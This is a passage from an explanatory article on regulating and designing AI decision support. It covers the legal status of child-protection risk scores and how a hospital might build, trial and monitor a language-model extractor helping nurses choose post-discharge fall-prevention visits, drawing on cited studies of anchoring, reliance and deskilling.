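Under Article 22, much depends on how workers use the score. If a score of 17 led to an investigation nearly every time, the agency would struggle to argue that its workers made the decision. The agency would have a good defence if its workers used the score as those in the Colorado trial did, where having it did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often. A family would also have to show that an investigation significantly affects them, which seems likely when officials can inspect their home and question their children.

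The agency could rely on a national law that authorised the score and provided safeguards. Under a GDPR recital, solely automated decisions should not concern a child. Recitals are not binding, but this one would count against such a score.

The five facts would lose much of their advantage if the agency told its workers to investigate every family with three earlier reports. Even with the same display, the count of reports would then determine the outcome without anyone weighing the facts, and a court might extend the SCHUFA reasoning to that count.

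The AI Act's high-risk rules may not apply at all, because Annex III doesn't specifically mention screening reports of child abuse. They could apply if the agency also used the system to decide which families receive essential public services, or if a family court used it to help establish the facts. If the use isn't listed, Article 14 doesn't apply even to the score, and the exemption in Article 6(3) is irrelevant.

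FDA's rules don't cover either display in a child protection office, because the software isn't meant to diagnose or treat a disease. They could apply if a hospital doctor used software to decide how to treat the same child. If the software found the broken arm on the X-ray, FDA would regulate it as a device. If it took "broken arm" from the radiologist's report, it would meet the first condition for avoiding device regulation, and FDA would then consider whether the doctor had enough time and information to check the software's output.

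## How should such a system be built and tested?

Suppose that a hospital can send a physiotherapist to the homes of some older patients after discharge, to reduce their risk of falling. A nurse decides who gets a visit. A language model can read each patient's whole record, and could give the nurse anything from a list of past falls to a finished visiting list. (The hospital and its figures are invented.)

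### Where the machine stops

Designers first choose the last step the model performs. If the record contains nearly everything that matters and the hospital can calculate a calibrated score from it, the nurse will probably do best with the score. Showing her quantities instead becomes more attractive when she knows relevant facts that the model lacks, or when the model is often wrong.

Task complexity may also matter. *Intelligent Decision Assistance Versus Automated Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Kühl and Satzger, 2021) cites research by Montazemi and colleagues in which recommendations worked better for simple tasks, while information without a recommendation worked better for complex ones.

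Time is another factor. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical staff a limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Participants made more correct decisions when AI provided both a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than when they had no AI. Their results with the summary alone were not significantly better than with no AI, but they also did not differ significantly from the results with both, so the experiment doesn't establish that the recommendation was necessary.

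Next, the designers list what the nurse knows that isn't in the record. They could go through 30 recent discharges with several nurses and write down every missing fact that influenced a decision, such as a steep staircase or a daughter who lives next door. If the same fact comes up in most cases, the hospital should add a field for it so that the model can use it. If the list is almost empty, the designers should reconsider showing a score. The case for quantities is strongest when the nurse's facts change the meaning of those in the record. For example, a fall on the stairs matters less if the patient is about to move to a ground-floor flat.

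### Defining a quantity and its permitted error

Two people recording "prior fall" may disagree about whether to count a slip from a chair or a fall ten years ago. A better definition would be "an unintended descent to the floor in the 12 months before admission, reported by the patient or a witness". Two experts can test this definition by applying it separately to the same 100 records.

Raw agreement can make a poor definition look good. Suppose that each expert finds a fall in 10 records, but that they have only five of those in common. They still agree on 90 of the 100 records, because both find no fall in 85. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. Two people who each said "yes" at random in 10% of cases would agree 82% of the time, so

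kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between experts, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Specialists can disagree considerably about real findings. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with veterinary radiologists, a related measure was 0.44 among the 10 to 13 experts who labelled each X-ray, although the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult images. If experts still disagree this much after the designers have revised a quantity's definition, nobody can say when the extractor is right, and the system probably shouldn't show that quantity.

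The designers then work back from the decision to set how much error each quantity may have. If a missed visit does five times as much harm as a needless one, the extractor should miss very few falls, even if it reports some that never happened, because the nurse can often rule out a false report by asking the patient. The hospital might accept false reports for one in ten patients without a fall, but no more than one missed fall in twenty.

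The test also has to include enough records to check the error limit. A model that misses 5% of falls has only about a 4.6% chance (0.95 to the power of 60) of catching every fall in 60 records that mention one. Missing none in 60 such records is therefore good evidence that the model's true miss rate is below 5%.

### Sources and display

Each value should link to the dated sentence or image it came from. An omission has no source to link to, so the display should also show what the model searched, for example "212 notes from 2019 to 2026, no fall mentioned, two scanned letters unreadable". A nurse can then see where a missed fall could be recorded.

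A short fixed list of values, each with its typical error, is a sensible starting point because nurses can learn it quickly and outsiders can examine it. Designers who prefer prose must choose how much detail to keep. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, tested an assistant that summarised people's own notes while they gathered information about two options. People combined the evidence more efficiently with summaries of the main point, and explored more with detailed ones. The assistant helped most when it was hard to predict how useful the next piece of information would be. Each of the two experiments had only 54 participants.

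The nurse also needs a way to postpone her decision. In one experiment with 876 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), advice that appeared automatically reduced the share of questions on which people withheld judgement by 33 percentage points. It also reduced their accuracy by 20 points when nothing was at stake and by about 13 when something was. A "need more information" button would at least let her record her doubt.

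### Asking for a judgement before showing a score

Finally, the designers decide whether to also show a score, and when. Researchers have tested asking people for their own answer before showing them the algorithm's, to reduce anchoring.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. In a quarter of the meals, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and this extraction error made its advice wrong.

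Some participants saw this output at once. Others first had to answer on their own, wait 30 seconds or click a button. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs cognitive forcing functions, because they are meant to make people think before they accept an answer.

| Found the main source of carbohydrates | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
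| In meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed its advice in 64% of answers if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% in the forcing designs. Both groups did far worse on these meals than people without AI, even though the missing ingredient was visible in the picture. Putting a source next to an extracted list doesn't ensure that people compare them.

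Overall accuracy barely changed. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore lowered accuracy by 5 points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when the AI was wrong. These effects cancel out if the AI is wrong in about 21% of cases (5/24), close to the 25% in the experiment. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the results give no reason to prefer having people answer first over simply delaying the advice.

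Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Who Goes First?*, 11 radiologists saw the AI's findings along with each X-ray, while eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its findings immediately reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. But the radiologists who diagnosed first revised only 70 of 10,560 findings after seeing the AI's. They were 90% accurate, the other group 91% and the AI 94%. Diagnosing first therefore brought no visible benefit, although the experiment was too small to detect such differences.

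Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 70 doctors a language model's analysis of written cases either before or after they gave their own. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, not a significant difference. The doctors who saw it second had scored 75% beforehand. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher (*p* = 0.026).

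The trial also exposed a flaw in letting the doctor go first. The model had access to the doctor's answers before it gave its own. In a sample of these cases, it listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model went first, the lists overlapped completely in 3% of cases. The software should calculate any score without the person's answer, so that it gives an independent second opinion.

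*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) reports a clear advantage for answering first in an experiment where 130 people tried two brain-teasers. They were right 67% of the time if they could answer before consulting ChatGPT, 49% if it was available from the start and 33% without it. Those who could answer first also consulted it about twice as much. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, however, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance.

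Quantities can anchor people too, as the heart-scan trial by He and colleagues suggested. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and their final estimates moved about halfway to the AI's number. Someone who first estimated 30% would typically settle near 40% if the AI's figure was 50%. This happened whether or not the AI's number was better, and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

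For the home visits, a reasonable design would show the quantities, ask the nurse for a provisional decision and then show the score. If her decision and the score conflict, she can go back to the sources. In an emergency it may be better to show everything at once. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when the recommendation came first.

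### Different support for different tasks

The best display for one task may not suit another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several displays on visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern, and on verbal reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Twenty students used each display. Each student answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them.

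On the puzzles, accuracy rose from 24.6% without AI to between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. It made no significant difference whether students saw only the AI's answer or also an explanation, a heat map or the probability of each option. On the law school questions, the display mattered a great deal:

| What students saw | Accuracy | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 48.5% | 27.5% |
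| The answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| The answer and a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

Only the students with the language model's explanations were more accurate than the AI, at 60%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems but are hard to apply to shapes. The two studies also used different models. On the law school questions, the AI's probabilities were a poor guide because they were often very high for wrong answers.

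Explanations can also increase confidence without improving decisions. In a separate experiment with 27 students, seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy on the puzzles from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but made the students more confident.

Every display with AI included the AI's answer, so the study does not show how well people would perform with quantities alone. It does suggest that a hospital should test displays on its own task instead of copying one that worked elsewhere.

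### A trial with five arms

The hospital can run such a test on past cases before anyone relies on the system. It randomly assigns nurses to one of four displays and, as a fifth arm, measures how the model performs alone.

| Arm | What the nurse sees besides the record | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Nothing | Baseline |
| Quantities | Extracted values with sources | Tests whether extraction helps |
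| Score | The risk of a fall | Tests whether one number works better than the values |
| Both | The values, then the score | Tests whether each adds to the other |
| Model alone | No nurse takes part | Tests whether the nurse adds anything |

The cases should come from the years before the hospital offered visits, so that the outcomes show who fell without a visit. Each case should also include information that only the nurse receives, such as an account of the discharge interview. Most earlier experiments left out such information.

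At least four of each nurse's 20 cases should contain an extraction error, such as an invented fall, a missed one or a wrong date. The software must calculate the score from the same wrong values, or it would have an unfair advantage. If such errors affect only 5% of real cases, analysts can reweight the results. With 88% accuracy on clean cases and 50% on faulty ones, the expected accuracy at work would be 0.95 × 88% + 0.05 × 50% = 86.1%. This figure may be too optimistic, because nurses who see many errors in a trial probably check more than they would on the ward.

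*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a common way to measure reliance, in which people answer, see the advice and answer again. But asking for a first answer is itself a forcing design, because it makes people commit to a judgment before they see the advice. The trial should therefore ask for a first answer only in arms where the finished system would ask for one.

The hospital should compare the arms by how harmful their mistakes are as well as how many there are. Suppose again that a missed visit is five times as harmful as a needless one.

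| Per 100 patients | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed visits | 9 | 3 |
| Needless visits | 2 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 85% |
| Total cost | 47 | 27 |

Display A is more accurate, but its mistakes are far more serious. The hospital should decide how many times worse one kind of mistake is than the other before it sees any results, since a different ratio could change which display does better.

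### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that the main comparison is between quantities and the score, and that the true accuracies are 89% and 85%. The usual standard is a test at the 5% level with 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The number of independent decisions per arm is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.89 × 0.11 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.89 − 0.85)² ≈ 1,100

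The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

Decisions by one nurse are not independent, because a careful nurse tends to be right more often in all her cases. If each nurse decides 20 cases and the correlation between her results is 0.1, the trial needs 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many decisions as it would if they were independent. That is about 3,200 decisions, or 160 nurses, per arm, and 640 nurses in total. Giving each nurse 40 cases would reduce the number only to about 135 per arm, and even with unlimited cases per nurse, each arm would need about 110.

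Few published experiments are this large. With the same correlation, the 200 decisions per display in the study by Cohen and colleagues provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. At accuracies near 50%, a comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 19 percentage points or more. The study could easily have missed real differences between the displays for the visual puzzles.

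The study would need fewer nurses if each one used all four displays, with five cases on each. Comparing each nurse's results across the displays removes the differences between careful and careless nurses, so about 200 nurses in total would be enough. However, what a nurse learns from one display may affect how she uses the next. Randomising the order of the displays balances this effect but doesn't remove it.

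The sample size for comparing costs needs a separate calculation. At the error rates in the cost table, the costs differ so much that about 560 independent decisions per arm would be enough. If the difference were half as large, the trial would need roughly four times as many.

### What to monitor after launch

If the system gives no recommendation, the hospital can't measure how often nurses override it, but it can record how often they correct an extracted value. It can also calculate the score in the background and count how often their decisions differ from it. Neither rate means much alone, since a drop in corrections could mean that the extraction has improved or that nobody is checking it. Reviewers should look at a random sample of cases, including some where the nurse changed nothing.

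The software can also log which sources nurses open. The log is most useful for measuring how often they open a value's source when an error in that value would have changed the decision. If they almost never do, the links are no longer protecting patients from such errors.

Extraction can become less accurate when the hospital changes its note templates or a supplier updates the model. Staff should rerun a fixed set of test records before every update and check 200 random values by hand each month. If the usual error rate is 5%, they will find about 10 errors a month. If the rate rises to 8%, they will find about 16, which could be due to chance in a single month. But 48 errors over three months, instead of the expected 30, would almost certainly reflect a real change.

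People may also lose skills they no longer practise. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such loss. Budzyń and colleagues, who conducted that study, followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose hospitals introduced software that detects growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

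The comparison covered 1,443 procedures, but seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also advised caution about blaming AI alone.

The result matters for quantities-only support because this software only points out possible growths and leaves treatment to the doctor. Schemmer and colleagues argue that withholding recommendations should help people keep their skills. That may be true for weighing evidence, but people who let a machine find the evidence could still get worse at finding it themselves.

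Losing some skills may not matter. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery couldn't open the abdomen to deal with complications. Surgeons can now treat many of those complications without open surgery.

The nurses in the example would still have to find falls in the record themselves whenever the software was down. Each could assess ten old records without it twice a year. Ten records are too few to judge one nurse reliably, but the pooled results would show any decline in skill across the hospital. Routine data can also reveal such a decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* uses a measure from Norway's national registry, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one growth of 5 mm or more.
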